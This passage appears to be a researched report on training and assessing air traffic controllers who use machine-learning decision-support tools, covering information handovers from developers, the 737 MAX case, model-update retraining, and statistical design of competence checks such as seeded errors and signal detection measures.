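| Plans traffic flows for the afternoon | An hour or more | The flow manager learns to explain calibration and distribution shift, and to compare forecasts with past results. |
| Suggests headings, as in the example | A minute or two | None |
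| Shows spacing between arrivals | Seconds | The controller learns a few rules and practises them. The assessor does more checking before release. |
| Issues headings itself unless the controller intervenes | Seconds | The controller also learns the tool's modes and practises taking over. The assessor examines rare and severe failures more closely. |

When there is less time to check a tool's output, the controller generally needs less theory and the people who prepare the tool need more. A flow manager who doubts a forecast can call a colleague or look at last week's figures, but a controller spacing arrivals can only apply what she already knows well. Participants in the French trial similarly thought explanations were more useful for planning than for urgent decisions.

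When a tool acts by itself, the controller has to notice that something is wrong and take over, rather than accept or reject a suggestion. Regular practice without the tool therefore becomes more important than further theory. IFATCA says that if a provider does not offer the necessary training and controllers' skills decline, the provider should reduce traffic to a level they can handle when the tool fails.

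## Who provides the training

In the conflict-resolution example, the controller could reject a bad suggestion because she knew that the tool did not receive speed instructions. The tool's developer knows this first, and the controller learns it only if her employer, a training organisation and an instructor each pass it on.

### From developer to controller

The developer's manual might list "speed: from flight plan" as the seventh of ten inputs, accurately but without warning of the hazard. Someone at the air navigation service provider, who knows that controllers give speed instructions all day, has to recognise the hazard. The training organisation then builds a simulator exercise around it, and the instructor explains why the suggestion failed. The controller learns to recheck the distance after any speed instruction.

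The first handover is probably the riskiest, because the developer may not see why the fact matters and the employer may not know it. In its 2024 guidance, EASA asks the developer for a concept of operations, which records the tool's limits and who does which task. The developer should also identify the expected users and state any assumptions about their training, qualifications and skills. An assumption that controllers will recheck distances is in effect a training requirement. EASA's objective does not mention passing these assumptions to whoever writes the course, so the employer should ask for them in the purchase contract.

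Most of the later documents already exist for conventional equipment. The older *Guidelines for ATS Upgrade Training* covers a training plan, a training manual, instructor guides, an assessment guide, manufacturers' reference manuals and quick reference guides. For a machine-learning tool, someone has to add the detailed test results, the known errors and the model version the course describes.

| Handover | What the recipient needs | Document | Likely loss |
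|---|---|---|---|
| Developer to employer | Inputs, missing inputs, period and area of the training data, test results by condition, known errors, assumed user training | Concept of operations, reference manual, test report | One average accuracy figure replaces the detailed results |
| Employer to training organisation | Local procedures, results of local trials, errors that controllers must catch | Safety assessment, training plan | The plan gives a course length but not the hazard behind it |
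| Training organisation to instructor | Objectives, exercises with wrong outputs, the cause of each error | Training manual, instructor and assessment guides | The instructor gets the script without the causes |
| Instructor to operator | Rules, the reasons for them, practice | Quick reference guide, simulator exercises | The operator remembers a rule but not when it applies |
| Training organisation to authority | The course and evidence that it covers the tool's limits | Application for approval | The authority sees the course but not the test results |

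The last column is inference, because none of this guidance records how often each loss happens.

Controllers could prevent some of these losses by joining the project early. IFATCA wants them to define the operational training requirements before a tool enters service, but observes that they often join only at the simulator or validation stage. By then the developer has usually settled the inputs. IFATCA also warns of gaps in accountability when a third party wrote the algorithm. In that case, even the company selling the tool may not have the test results.

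The authority acts last and relies on everyone else's documents. The *Checklist for an Approval of Unit Conversion Training* (2025), used by the Civil Aviation Authority of Thailand (CAAT), requires a formal safety assessment to determine whether a change calls for extra training. The training organisation marks whether it complies and gives a reference, which an official then checks. A "yes" shows that someone made an assessment, but not that the assessor had seen the developer's results. In its September paper, EASA suggests that authorities ask what expertise, audit access and test evidence they need, and which parts call for independent assessment.

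### What Boeing did not tell 737 MAX pilots

The Boeing 737 MAX is a well-documented case of information lost at the first handover. Its Manoeuvring Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS) moved the horizontal stabiliser to push the nose down when a sensor indicated that the wing was meeting the air at too steep an angle. MCAS followed fixed rules rather than using machine learning, and it acted by itself instead of advising the pilots. False readings from a single sensor triggered it repeatedly before the crashes of Lion Air flight 610 in October 2018 and Ethiopian Airlines flight 302 in March 2019, which together killed 346 people.

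In their 2019 final report on the Lion Air crash, Indonesia's accident investigators, the KNKT, listed the lack of guidance on MCAS in manuals and training as a contributing factor because it made it harder for crews to respond. They also found that Boeing had made incorrect assumptions about how crews would react to a malfunction. EASA's guidance now asks developers of AI systems to write down their assumptions about users.

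In *The Design, Development and Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020), the US House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure reported that Boeing's chief technical pilot for the 737 asked the FAA in March 2016 to let Boeing leave MCAS out of the crew manual, and the FAA agreed. Boeing was extending MCAS to lower speeds at about that time, but the FAA group that decided what training pilots needed did not know this. Pilots of earlier 737s could therefore move to the MAX after a short computer-based course that did not mention MCAS.

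Boeing had a financial reason to keep the course short. According to the House committee, the company had promised Southwest Airlines a discount of $1 million per aircraft if the FAA required simulator training for the airline's pilots.

Reporting from pilots was also incomplete. The day before the accident, a different crew had met the same fault in the same Lion Air aircraft, switched off the electric stabiliser trim and landed safely. Their entry in the maintenance log left out the continuous stall warning and the procedure they had used, and the KNKT lists this omission as another contributing factor. A controller's report on a bad suggestion is similarly important, because the next controller may receive the same suggestion within hours.

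After the first 737 MAX crash, Boeing and the FAA sent crews written instructions for responding to the symptoms. The second crash followed four months later. This is a reason to doubt that a written notice is enough for a failure that demands quick action, though it is not a clean test, because the aircraft's design had not changed either. In November 2020, the FAA made simulator training a condition of the MAX's return to service.

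Even an honest developer of a learned model can list only the errors that testing revealed, whereas Boeing's engineers could have described MCAS completely because they had written its rules.

### Choosing between the possible providers

The developer of any tool has a conflict of interest in training its operators. Long training makes the product more expensive to adopt, and a frank list of errors may put off buyers. Fear of liability may have the opposite effect, leading the developer to list so many warnings that operators can't pick out the important ones.

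The developer can fairly claim to know the tool's limits best, since only it has the training data and the full test results. That is a reason to require it to share the facts, but not to let it decide how much training those facts call for. Its knowledge also has gaps. For example, it may never have tested the tool on a procedure that only one unit uses.

The ratings below are judgements, and a particular organisation may do better or worse.

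| Candidate | Knowledge of the tool | Knowledge of the job | Independence | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Developer or manufacturer | Best | Depends on its advisers | Low, because it sells the tool | Often hidden in the purchase price |
| Employer | Good if it runs its own trials | Best | Mixed, because it chose the tool and needs staff back on shift | Instructors' and simulator time |
| Outside training organisation | Second-hand | Good in general, weaker on one unit | Moderate, because the employer pays it | A fee for each course |
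| Regulator | Sees the approval evidence | Varies | Would be approving its own course | High for a small expert staff |
| University | Good on machine learning, weak on the tool | Weak | High, unless the developer funds it | Low per person for a shared module |
| EUROCONTROL | Best for tools it builds, otherwise second-hand | Good | Low for tools it builds | Shared between countries |

The employer is best placed to run the course on a particular tool, because it can build exercises from its own traffic. EUROCONTROL's control centre at Maastricht already does this for other training. Its instructors and training staff developed a course around the centre's own procedures, traffic patterns and systems, according to ATC Network's *EUROCONTROL MUAC marks significant milestone in student air traffic controller training*. Small units may have to buy help from a company such as DFS Aviation Services,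 whose *Conversion Training* ranges from classroom briefings to advanced simulations, depending on the type and scope of the change. Such a company can provide the teaching method, but it still needs the local facts from the employer.

General ideas such as calibration are the same in every unit, so it would be wasteful for each employer to write its own lesson on them. If a good two-hour module takes 200 hours to prepare, thirty employers working separately would need 6,000 hours, while a shared module would need 200 plus some time for translation. EUROCONTROL could produce the shared module with a university. It reports that EASA has certified its course on information security management, which is a precedent in another subject.

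The ATM Training Team, which EASA (2025) hosted last November, advises on air traffic management training across Europe and specifies what training to develop. It could agree on the content of a shared module without waiting for a change in the law. EUROCONTROL should not be the only judge of training for tools it has built, such as COAST.

### Whether instructors know enough

A unit that buys its first machine-learning tool has no experienced users to teach the others. The developer's engineers can explain the tool's inputs and tests, but few of them have controlled traffic. The best first instructors are probably controllers who took part in the trials, because they have seen the tool fail on traffic they know. If controllers join the project late, the unit will have few such instructors.

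When a trainee handles live traffic during on-the-job training, European rules require the instructor to have "exactly the same information" as the trainee and to be able to intervene immediately. Luftfartstilsynet's *Compliance matrix OJTI STDI and assessor training* sets out this requirement for Norwegian training organisations. If the tool shows its suggestion or explanation only on the trainee's screen, the instructor cannot tell whether the trainee is following bad advice. The unit would need to show the same output at the instructor's position.

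EASA's 2026 decision supports stricter qualification requirements for controllers' instructors and assessors, based on the competence they can demonstrate, though EASA's summary of the decision does not mention AI. For conversion courses, EASA's *FAQ n.21813* (2016) recommends that examiners have detailed knowledge of the training objectives and the subjects they examine. An examiner who cannot explain why a spacing figure was wrong would not meet that recommendation for a course on a spacing tool.

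Heads of training at airlines and flight schools have discussed AI mainly as something instructors use in their own teaching. The publisher Halldale runs meetings for them. In Halldale's *Heads of Training Push for AI Oversight; EASA Sets Out Its Response*, they recommend that:

- instructors keep authority over critical assessments
- instructors check AI-generated material before students see it
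- AI that marks students' work explain why an answer was wrong
- schools keep a log of the AI's decisions.

The "response" in the title is Halldale's comparison of these recommendations with the specifications EASA proposed in November 2025. Halldale finds that EASA agrees with the recommendations on human authority, understandable explanations and telling people when they are dealing with AI, but offers little on the privacy of trainees' data. Neither the recommendations nor the comparison covers what instructors must know to teach others about a machine-learning tool.

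Aviation heads of training who met in the US this year agreed that success with AI in training depends on sound governance, capable instructors and decisions based on evidence, according to Halldale's *WATS 2026 Heads of Training Report Highlights Key Priorities for Aviation Training* (2026). They also called for investment in instructor development. These priorities came from closed discussions, and a school could not use them as a standard for qualifying instructors.

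An employer could set its own standard for instructors before the course begins. It could give each instructor five recorded cases, three with wrong outputs and two with correct ones, and ask for the cause of each error and the cue that was available to the controller. An instructor who reports an error in a correct output is not ready to teach appropriate reliance.

### Courses on offer in 2025 and 2026

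Aviation staff can take short courses and workshops on AI, but few of these teach controllers or pilots to use a machine-learning tool on duty.

| Event | Length | Audience | Content |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Awareness in Aviation, September 2026 | 3 days | Airlines, service providers, airports, authorities, senior managers, representatives of staff associations | AI concepts, uses in aviation, regulation, liability, just culture |
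| Workshop at the APATS training conference, 2025 | 3 hours | Training leaders | Using AI in competency-based training |
| FAA roundtable at the ASCEND summit, 2026 | One informal session | People in flight training | Lesson planning, feedback, accuracy, privacy, over-reliance |

The most substantial course is *AI Awareness in Aviation*, from the Dutch aviation training organisation JAA TO. It runs for three days, from 9:00 to 17:00, and costs €1,860 per person. Participants learn to describe AI's basic concepts and to develop an AI strategy for their organisation, which suits a manager or a union representative. Training 200 controllers would cost €372,000 at list price and take them away from traffic for a total of 4,800 hours, including breaks. They would still need to learn their own tool's inputs and known errors.

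The two shorter events are about teaching with AI. Halldale's *Live from APATS* (2025) reports that the chief executive of the Airline Pilot Club led the workshop and launched a product for analysing training at the same conference. Anyone booking such a session should ask how much of it will be a sales presentation. FAASTeam's *ASCEND 2026* (2026) describes the roundtable, which the FAA's safety outreach team runs, as a chance to share useful tools and concerns.

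The Swedish exercise on false aircraft positions trained working controllers, but only as a research trial. No controller or pilot licence in Europe, the UK or the United States requires any of this training. JAA TO calls its course a stepping stone towards a future "EASA Part-AI", which is not yet a rule.

Training schools expect demand to grow. In CANSO's *New skills for the next generation*, Miguel Villegas, head of the training school at the Spanish company Skyway, says that future controllers will need a thorough understanding of how AI makes decisions. A school could spend days teaching this without succeeding. *Human Factors Requirements for Human-AI Teaming in Aviation* (2025) argues instead that no amount of theory will enable pilots to follow an AI system's reasoning unless the system also provides explanations. Both positions allow for teaching what a tool is meant to achieve and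 which data it uses, which a course can cover in an hour or two.

### How the UK health service divides its staff

In *Developing Healthcare Workers' Confidence in Artificial Intelligence* (2022), Health Education England and the NHS AI Lab proposed a way to decide who needs which course. They group staff by their role towards AI instead of by profession, and one person can belong to several groups. The last column below applies this grouping to air traffic control and is not part of their work.

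| Group | Role in the health service | Nearest equivalent in air traffic control |
|---|---|---|
| Shapers | Set national policy and rules | EASA and national authorities |
| Drivers | Lead adoption in a region or hospital trust | Senior managers at the service provider |
| Creators | Develop AI tools | The developer and controllers on the design team |
| Embedders | Install, evaluate and monitor tools | Safety assessors, technicians and training staff |
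| Users | Use the tools in their work | Controllers and supervisors |

The division is useful because it identifies the embedders. In aviation, their work is split among several departments, and it may be nobody's job to get test results from the developer into the training course. A service provider could give that job to one named person for each tool.

The division also bases training on what people do with a tool rather than on their job titles. A controller who spends two days a week evaluating a tool is both an embedder and a user, so she needs the deeper knowledge that the table of roles sets out for safety assessors, while a colleague who only uses the tool does not.

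The health service's model is less helpful within its largest group, "Users", which includes both a doctor who can think about a result overnight and a nurse who has to act on an alarm at once. Air traffic control has the same range, from flow managers to approach controllers. The model is based on published literature and interviews, so it is not evidence that staff trained according to it make better decisions.

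### What a model update should trigger

A course covers one version of a tool, and developers may later release another. IFATCA's policy calls for adequate training before new or modified equipment is introduced, and for a refresher course at least once a year. A retrained model is modified equipment even if the screen looks the same. The policy is probably stricter than most current practice.

A full course for every release would be impractical. Even a half-hour briefing for 200 controllers takes 100 hours of their time, or 1,200 hours a year if the developer releases a new version each month. Quarterly releases would cut that to 400 hours. The employer can insist on fewer releases, except for urgent safety corrections.

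The improvement in average accuracy is a poor guide to how much training a release needs. Suppose the employer replays 10,000 recorded cases through both versions. The old version gets 9,500 right and the new one 9,600, so the release note reports an improvement from 95 to 96 per cent. But the new version might have corrected 250 old errors and introduced 150 new ones. If 120 of the new errors involve arrivals from the north, controllers who have learned to trust the tool for those flights need to know about them before their next shift.

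The employer should therefore ask what the operator must now do differently:

| Response | When it is enough | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Written notice | Inputs, limits, known errors and the operator's task are the same, and replayed traffic shows no new pattern of errors | The developer retrains the model on another year of similar traffic |
| Briefing before the next shift, with a chance to ask questions | A limit or known error has changed, but the operator can handle it with a simple rule | The tool no longer handles one aircraft type reliably |
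| Retraining in the simulator | The operator has to notice a new kind of failure, change a habit or take over in a new way | The tool begins to issue headings itself unless the controller intervenes |

An improvement to a tool can also require retraining. Suppose a new version of the conflict-resolution tool receives speed instructions, but only those that controllers enter electronically. Controllers who hear that the developer has "fixed" the speed problem may stop rechecking, although the tool still misses instructions they give only by radio. They would need to practise a more complicated rule.

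The order of an airline's conversion course is a useful model for training on a large change to a tool. Under the UK CAA's *AMC1 ORO.FC.220 Operator conversion training and checking*, where "operator" means the airline, pilots start with ground training on systems and on normal, abnormal and emergency procedures. They then complete training and checks in the aircraft or simulator before flying under supervision. Controllers could likewise pass whatever test the employer sets, then use a substantially changed tool with a supervisor present for their first few shifts.

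Getting approval for a change to the training may take longer than updating the software. Luftfartstilsynet's *Compliance matrix Unit Training Plans/programs* (2017) shows that when a training organisation needs prior approval for a change, it may introduce the change only after the authority has formally agreed. If a new software release makes the approved course wrong, the employer should keep using the old release until the new course is ready. If the old release is unsafe, the employer should withdraw the tool and have controllers work without it.

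Going back to an earlier version requires the same decision, because controllers who have spent three months with the new version may have forgotten the old one's errors, and those who joined since never learned them.

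## How competence is checked before and after deployment

Someone can complete a course on a decision-support tool and still be unable to use it safely. Air traffic control already has five ways of checking this: written tests, oral questions, simulator exercises, supervised live work and periodic rechecks. The table applies them to the conflict-resolution tool in the earlier example, which does not receive the controller's speed instructions. A seeded error is a wrong output that an examiner deliberately puts into an exercise.

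| Check | What it measures | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Written test | Knowledge of the tool's inputs, limits and fallback procedure | Whether the controller uses that knowledge with traffic on the screen |
| Oral questioning | The reasons behind a decision | Whether she would notice the problem without a question |
| Simulator exercise with seeded errors | Whether she rejects wrong outputs and accepts right ones while busy | Faults nobody knows about; few errors fit into one session |
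| Supervised live work | Use of the tool in real traffic, with real colleagues | Serious errors, which may not occur while the supervisor is there |
| Periodic recheck | Whether she has kept the skill and learned about new versions | Lapses between checks |

### Written tests

A written test can include definitions of terms such as overfitting, but questions about specific situations are much closer to an air traffic controller's work. For example, a controller could be told that she has just slowed a northbound aircraft to 430 knots and asked which of the tool's figures she should now stop using.

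In *AI Literacy Assessment Revisited*, Bogart, Warrier and colleagues (2025) used both general AI-literacy questions and scenario questions in a US Navy robotics course. One question on the original general test asked which research field is a part of AI. The scenario test described situations such as a model that predicts landing-gear failures but has learned from vague maintenance reports, and asked how that would affect the model. Trainees did better on short quizzes after the teaching modules, but their scores on the general test did not rise significantly. Scores on a rewritten version of the general test, given to a second group, did not rise significantly either.

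Ten people had results for both tests and three practical tasks. Scenario scores correlated more strongly than general scores with explaining decisions in writing (0.70 against 0.24) and with preparing images to train a recognition model (0.61 against 0.43), but less strongly with collecting a dataset (0.39 against 0.51). Chance could easily produce differences of this size in a group of ten. Controllers also do not prepare training data in their work. The study gives a reason to try scenario questions but does not prove that they predict performance at a working position.

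Written tests also go out of date. Bogart and colleagues removed a question that assumed AI could not understand irony. Questions about a specific tool's inputs can become wrong with the next release, so the provider has to review them whenever the version changes.

### Why self-rated AI literacy is weak evidence

Asking people how well they understand AI is easier than testing them. *How to Assess AI Literacy* (Zhang, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) compared the two methods with 288 serving and trainee teachers in Taiwan. The teachers rated their own abilities and answered multiple-choice questions, many set in classroom situations.

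Correlations between the four self-rated components and the three tested ones ranged from 0.07 to 0.24. Even at 0.24, self-ratings account for only about 6 per cent of the variation in test scores. Short questionnaires are imprecise, which lowers correlations, but correcting the highest figure with the study's reliability estimates raises it only to about 0.32.

Using statistical grouping, the researchers identified 43 teachers who rated themselves highly but had lower test scores, and 59 who rated themselves low but scored near the average. An employer who excused people with high self-ratings from a course would have excused the first group and trained the second. When the researchers separately analysed teachers with and without earlier AI-literacy training, only the trained teachers included a group that overrated itself (75 of 186). The mismatch was mild and the training may not have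 caused it. Still, employers often hand out self-rating questionnaires at the end of a course, when confidence may have risen more than knowledge.

Verí (2026), in *Beyond AI Literacy*, combined three other studies with a reported total of 2,765 people and found an average correlation of 0.055 between self-ratings and objective test scores (95 per cent confidence interval −0.047 to 0.156). The estimate is fragile because all three studies come from one research programme, and the largest, which has 77 per cent of the weight, reports a p-value that does not match its correlation and sample size. In one of the three, however, a new objective test correlated at 0.58 with another objective test but at only 0.04 with self-ratings. *Objective Measurement of AI Literacy* (2025), which introduced the new test, attributes such gaps to the difference between what people know and what they think they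 know.

None of these studies tested controllers or pilots. Self-ratings can also be useful alongside a test score, because comparing the two shows who is both confident and wrong.

A high score on a general objective test doesn't show that an operator understands her own tool. One short version has 12 questions and norms for German-speaking adults, whose median score is 8. A controller could answer all 12 correctly without knowing where her tool gets the speeds it uses. Verí finds no basis for using such scores as pass marks at work.

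### Oral questioning

According to Carvell and colleagues, written and oral exams in the British basic course already cover aviation law and the understanding of air traffic control systems. Questions about a new tool would fit in these exams.

An examiner could replay a recorded case, stop it when the tool makes a suggestion, and ask the controller what she would do next and why. Follow-up questions can show whether she understands a rule or has only memorised it. For example, the examiner might ask whether she would still recheck the distance if the speed instruction had gone to a third aircraft that the suggestion does not involve.

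When an examiner stops the replay, the operator can infer that something may be wrong, and examiners may differ in how much they hint. The provider can reduce both problems by using a fixed set of cases in which most of the tool's suggestions are right, and by having examiners begin each case with the same open question.

### Simulator exercises: rejecting more is not judging better

A simulator exercise can show whether a controller notices a wrong output without a prompt. The examiner needs two rates:

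- H is the share of wrong outputs that she rejects.
- F is the share of right outputs that she rejects.

If the tool fails to alert the operator to a conflict, she has no output to reject, so H is the share of such conflicts that she finds in time.

Langer, Baum and Schlicker (2024), in *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems*, propose using signal detection theory to study how well people catch a system's errors. The theory separates sensitivity, which is how well someone can tell wrong outputs from right ones, from response bias, which is how readily they report an error. Suppose every output gives the controller some impression of being wrong, and she rejects it when the impression passes her threshold. Wrong outputs give stronger impressions on average, but the two distributions overlap. If both are normal with the same spread, the distance between their centres is

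d′ = z(H) − z(F)

Here z converts a share into standard deviations from the middle of a normal curve, so z(0.50) is 0 and z(0.84) is about 1. A controller who rejects the same share of right and wrong outputs has a d′ of 0, however many she rejects.

The table compares two invented controllers. The last two rows assume 2,000 outputs in service, of which 100 are wrong.

| | Controller A | Controller B |
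|---|---|---|
| H | 0.80 | 0.95 |
| F | 0.10 | 0.60 |
| z(H) | 0.84 | 1.64 |
| z(F) | −1.28 | 0.25 |
| d′ | 2.1 | 1.4 |
| Wrong outputs rejected | 80 of 100 | 95 of 100 |
| Right outputs rejected | 190 of 1,900 | 1,140 of 1,900 |

B catches 15 more errors than A but rejects 950 more good outputs, and is worse at telling errors from good outputs. An examiner who counted only the errors caught would prefer B, even though B might as well work without the tool.

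A single score can hide the opposite problem. Suppose one controller has an H of 0.90 and an F of 0.30, while another has 0.70 and 0.10. Both have a d′ of 1.8, and both decide correctly 80 per cent of the time in an exercise where half the outputs are wrong. In service, with the same 2,000 outputs as before, the first would catch 90 errors and reject 570 good outputs, while the second would catch 70 and reject 190. According to *Same Performance, Hidden Bias* (2026), evaluations based on accuracy can miss such a shift in threshold. The examiner should record H and F separately and use d′ only as a supplement.

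The better threshold depends partly on the tool. According to *Beyond AI advice* (2026), a neutral threshold works best when the person and the AI are about equally accurate, and a greater readiness to accept advice helps when the AI is more accurate. That result assumes all errors are equally serious, but a unit might reasonably accept more unnecessary rejections of advice to avoid one loss of separation.

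The formula also needs an adjustment when a controller catches every error, because z(1) is infinite. *Weighing votes in human-machine collaboration for hazard recognition* (2022) uses a standard correction that replaces a rate of 1 with (n − 0.5)/n and a rate of 0 with 0.5/n. With this correction and an F of 0.10, a controller who catches all three errors in an exercise has a d′ of 2.2, and one who catches all 30 has 3.4. Most of that difference comes from the number of errors in the exercise, so examiners should not compare d′ between sessions of very different lengths.

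### How many seeded errors a check needs

Suppose a controller really catches a share p of wrong outputs, and her decisions are independent. Her chance of catching all n seeded errors is pⁿ. To show with 95 per cent confidence that she catches at least 90 per cent, the exercise has to be long enough that someone at exactly 90 per cent would have at most a 5 per cent chance of a perfect score:

0.90ⁿ ≤ 0.05, so n ≥ log(0.05) / log(0.90) = 28.4

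The examiner therefore needs 29 errors with no misses. Showing at least 95 per cent detection takes 59.

A realistic simulator session might include three tool errors. A controller who catches only half of all errors would still catch all three one time in eight. At 95 per cent confidence, a perfect score shows only that she detects at least 37 per cent of errors (the cube root of 0.05). To show that she detects at least 90 per cent, she would have to catch 29 errors without a miss, which would take ten sessions. Showing 95 per cent would take 59 errors and twenty sessions. If the unit held one session a year, the developer would probably replace the tool before she had completed the first ten.

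Longer tests with a no-miss rule also fail many good controllers, as the next table shows.

| Controller's real detection rate | Chance of passing: 3 of 3 | Chance of passing: 29 of 29 | Chance of passing: at least 45 of 46 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 13% | Almost 0 | Almost 0 |
| 90% | 73% | 5% | 5% |
| 95% | 86% | 23% | 32% |
| 99% | 97% | 75% | 92% |

Allowing one miss raises the number of errors the test needs from 29 to 46. This change is fairer to the best controllers, but a controller who catches 95 per cent of errors would still fail two times out of three.

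In practice, a provider needs even more seeded errors, because they are rarely independent. A controller who has caught one missing speed instruction will be looking for the next. The Berlin experiments suggest that someone who detects wrong headings may still overlook missing alerts, so a provider that wanted a separate guarantee for each of three kinds of failure would need 87 seeded errors.

A session with three seeded errors can reveal a serious weakness, and the debriefing can show why the controller missed an error, but three errors are too few to certify one person's detection rate. The results are more informative for the whole unit. If 200 controllers each face three errors, the provider has 600 decisions, enough to estimate a detection rate near 85 per cent to within about three percentage points. The exercises should use many different errors, because if every controller faces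 the same three, the result shows only how hard those three are to detect.

Rejection of correct suggestions is easier to measure than acceptance of wrong ones, because a session contains many more correct suggestions. If 57 of a session's 60 suggestions are correct, a controller who rejects half of those 57 is easy to identify.

### Supervised live work

Supervised shifts include things a simulator leaves out, such as colleagues' habits, interruptions and the pressure of delaying real flights. A supervisor can see whether the controller checks the tool's suggestions, and whether she stops when traffic builds up.

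A supervisor cannot choose when the tool fails. Suppose a controller works five supervised shifts, with four hours at the position in each, and the tool makes 20 suggestions an hour, or 400 in total. If one suggestion in 2,000 has a serious fault, there is an 82 per cent chance that she will not see any. Faultless supervised work is therefore good evidence that she can use the tool when it is working normally, but weak evidence that she can detect its errors.

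The supervisor may also overlook a wrong suggestion. The provider can replay the recorded traffic afterwards, identify the suggestions that would have gone wrong, and see what the controller did with them.

### Rechecks, rare errors and airport X-ray screening

Airport security has a working system for continuously checking the competence of its X-ray screeners. Real weapons in cabin bags are rare, so a supervisor could watch a screener for weeks without seeing her encounter one. Many X-ray machines therefore use threat image projection, in which software inserts a picture of a fictional gun, knife or bomb into the image of a real passenger's bag. If the screener reports the item, the machine displays a message that it was fictional. If she doesn't, it displays a message that she missed it. Her employer gets a record of her performance during ordinary shifts.

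Threat image projection needs time to produce a reliable result for one screener. In *Using threat image projection data for assessing individual screener performance* (2005), Hofer and Schwaninger recommended combining data until the sample is large enough, and using a large library of images that represent real threats. They also pointed out that some images are harder than others, so two screeners' scores may not be comparable.

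People miss rare targets more often than common ones. In *Rare items often missed in visual searches* (2005), Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner asked volunteers to look for tools in cluttered images. They missed 7 per cent of the targets when half the images contained one, and 30 per cent when one image in 100 did.

Wolfe and colleagues later found the same effect in 125 newly trained US airport screeners, in *Prevalence effects in newly trained airport checkpoint screeners* (2013). The screeners detected more threats when half the bags contained one than when at most one in 20 did. Laboratory researchers attribute much of this effect to a change of threshold, because people who rarely find a target become less willing to report one, which lowers both H and F.

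A simulator exercise can therefore overstate how well a controller will do in service. If three of 60 suggestions are wrong in the exercise and one in 500 is wrong on duty, she may catch a considerably smaller share of the wrong suggestions on duty. The screeners did better with rare threats just after a block with many threats and immediate feedback, so a few practice cases before a shift might help controllers too, though nobody appears to have tested this with them.

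Air traffic control cannot copy the X-ray method directly. A controller may turn an aircraft within seconds of seeing a suggestion, whereas a bag can wait on the belt, so a fictional suggestion could create a real conflict. A safer version would use recorded traffic on a spare screen. If a controller judged four short cases a week for 45 weeks, and one case in six was wrong, she would see 30 wrong outputs in a year, just enough for the 29-error calculation. This would take perhaps five minutes a week. The cases would test her judgement, but not whether she notices an error while busy with other traffic.

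### Adding a tool to existing assessments

ICAO's competency framework for controllers already covers the handling of degraded equipment. An assessor could apply three of the observable behaviours that IFATCA quotes from it to a decision-support tool:

| Observable behaviour | What an assessor might see with the conflict-resolution tool |
|---|---|
| OB 6.7: detects that systems or equipment have degraded | The controller notices that suggestions no longer change when a flight plan does |
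| OB 6.8: assesses the impact of a degraded mode | She works out which aircraft have outdated plans and stops using the tool's distances for them |
| OB 6.9: follows the procedures for a degraded mode | She returns to manual separation and tells her supervisor |

The fit is imperfect. "Degraded" suggests equipment working worse than usual, but a learned model can give a wrong output while working exactly as built. A unit could add a behaviour for this case, such as "compares suggestions with information the tool does not receive". It should also assess whether the controller accepts sound suggestions, which the three behaviours do not cover.

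An organisation can derive a group of competencies for a particular role from an ICAO framework. EASA calls this group an adapted competency model. It defines assessment as collecting evidence from observable behaviours to determine whether a person meets the required level of performance. Under this definition, neither a certificate of attendance nor a self-rating is an assessment.

For a controller who is new to a unit, the tool would become part of the course for the unit endorsement. EASA's *ATCO.D.045 Composition of unit training* lists four subjects that the training must include, and each has an obvious place for the tool:

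- Operational procedures would cover when controllers may use it.
- Task-specific aspects would cover its inputs and known errors.
- Abnormal and emergency situations would cover seeded errors and the loss of the tool.
- Human factors would cover automation bias.

Controllers who already hold the endorsement would encounter the tool first in conversion training and then in continuation training, which keeps endorsements valid, according to SKYbrary's *Regulation 2015/340*.

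European units will soon have to revise their documents anyway, because an amendment to the controller licensing regulation introduces competency-based training and assessment. The summary *Regulation 2025/2143 amending Regulation 2015/340 as regards ATCO CBTA and virtual training* gives 1 January 2029 as the main date of application, with some provisions applying since 13 May 2026. According to the preamble on EUR-Lex, the delay gives providers time to adapt their unit competence schemes. A unit that expects to introduce a machine-learning tool could include the assessment in the same revision.

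European airline crews normally take a proficiency check with their airline every six months, usually in a simulator. If the cockpit had a tool that recommends diversion airports, the examiner could test the crew's use of it by announcing a runway closure at the recommended airport in a radio message that the tool would not receive. The crew would pass by noticing that the recommendation was out of date and choosing another airport. Examiners already simulate engine failures and bad weather, so the new item would take minutes, but it might displace something else from a full session.

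### How examiners grade

Carvell and colleagues' trial, which put two software agents through the British basic course, also shows in unusual detail how examiners judge simulator work. One agent, Hawk, followed rules drawn from experts, and the other, Falcon, searched for efficient flight paths; neither was a learned model.

Each agent controlled traffic in three 30-minute examination runs. An instructor watched each run and wrote a report grading safety, controlling, planning and coordination as Fully, Mostly, Partly or Not Achieved. A certified assessor then used all three reports to decide whether each competency was satisfactory. The agent had to be satisfactory in every competency to pass.

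There was no fixed pass mark. The assessor examined every grade below Fully Achieved. Small isolated errors were unlikely to cause a failure, but a pattern of repeated errors could. In January 2025, Hawk was unsatisfactory in all four areas. By August, after its developers had revised it, Hawk was satisfactory in every area except safety.

The safety grades are the most useful precedent for checking how operators use a tool. Falcon and Hawk both failed, although the assessor found that both had kept aircraft apart throughout. Hawk issued one unsafe clearance and failed six times to ensure separation, meaning that the aircraft would not have stayed safely apart if a pilot had responded late or the wind had changed. By the same standard, a controller who accepts a bad suggestion has made a safety error even if one of the aircraft happens to turn away.

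Examiners can grade the same performance differently. In one study, at least seven instructors independently graded each of 19 recorded runs, some by human trainees and some by AI agents. The average rank correlation between instructors was 0.59, where 1 would be perfect agreement. Carvell and colleagues call this agreement strong, and it was far better than chance, but a borderline candidate's result could still depend on which instructor graded the run. Grades will probably vary more at first when the tool is new, because examiners have less experience with it. The provider should state in advance what counts as catching an error, such as rejecting the tool's suggestion before giving the pilot an instruction, and ask a second assessor to review borderline cases.

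### Pass marks, expiry and what follows a failure

Verí proposes separate requirements, including automatic failure for some unsafe actions, rather than an average across all the checks. An average would be a poor pass mark because a controller who accepted a dangerous suggestion could still pass with a high written score. Verí acknowledges that no study has shown that separate requirements work better than simpler scoring.

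A unit could begin with the illustrative rules below and adjust them when it has results.

| Check | Requirement to pass |
|---|---|
| Written test | All questions on limits that could endanger aircraft correct; 80 per cent of the rest |
| Oral questioning | Correct action and reason in each case |
| Simulator exercise | No accepted output that would breach minimum separation; no more than 15 per cent of right outputs rejected |
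| Supervised live work | Satisfactory in every competency |

As calculated above, the simulator rule is weak because three errors are too few to distinguish good controllers from average ones. The assessor should therefore investigate any miss. A controller who noticed the speed change but misjudged the distance needs different help from one who never looked.

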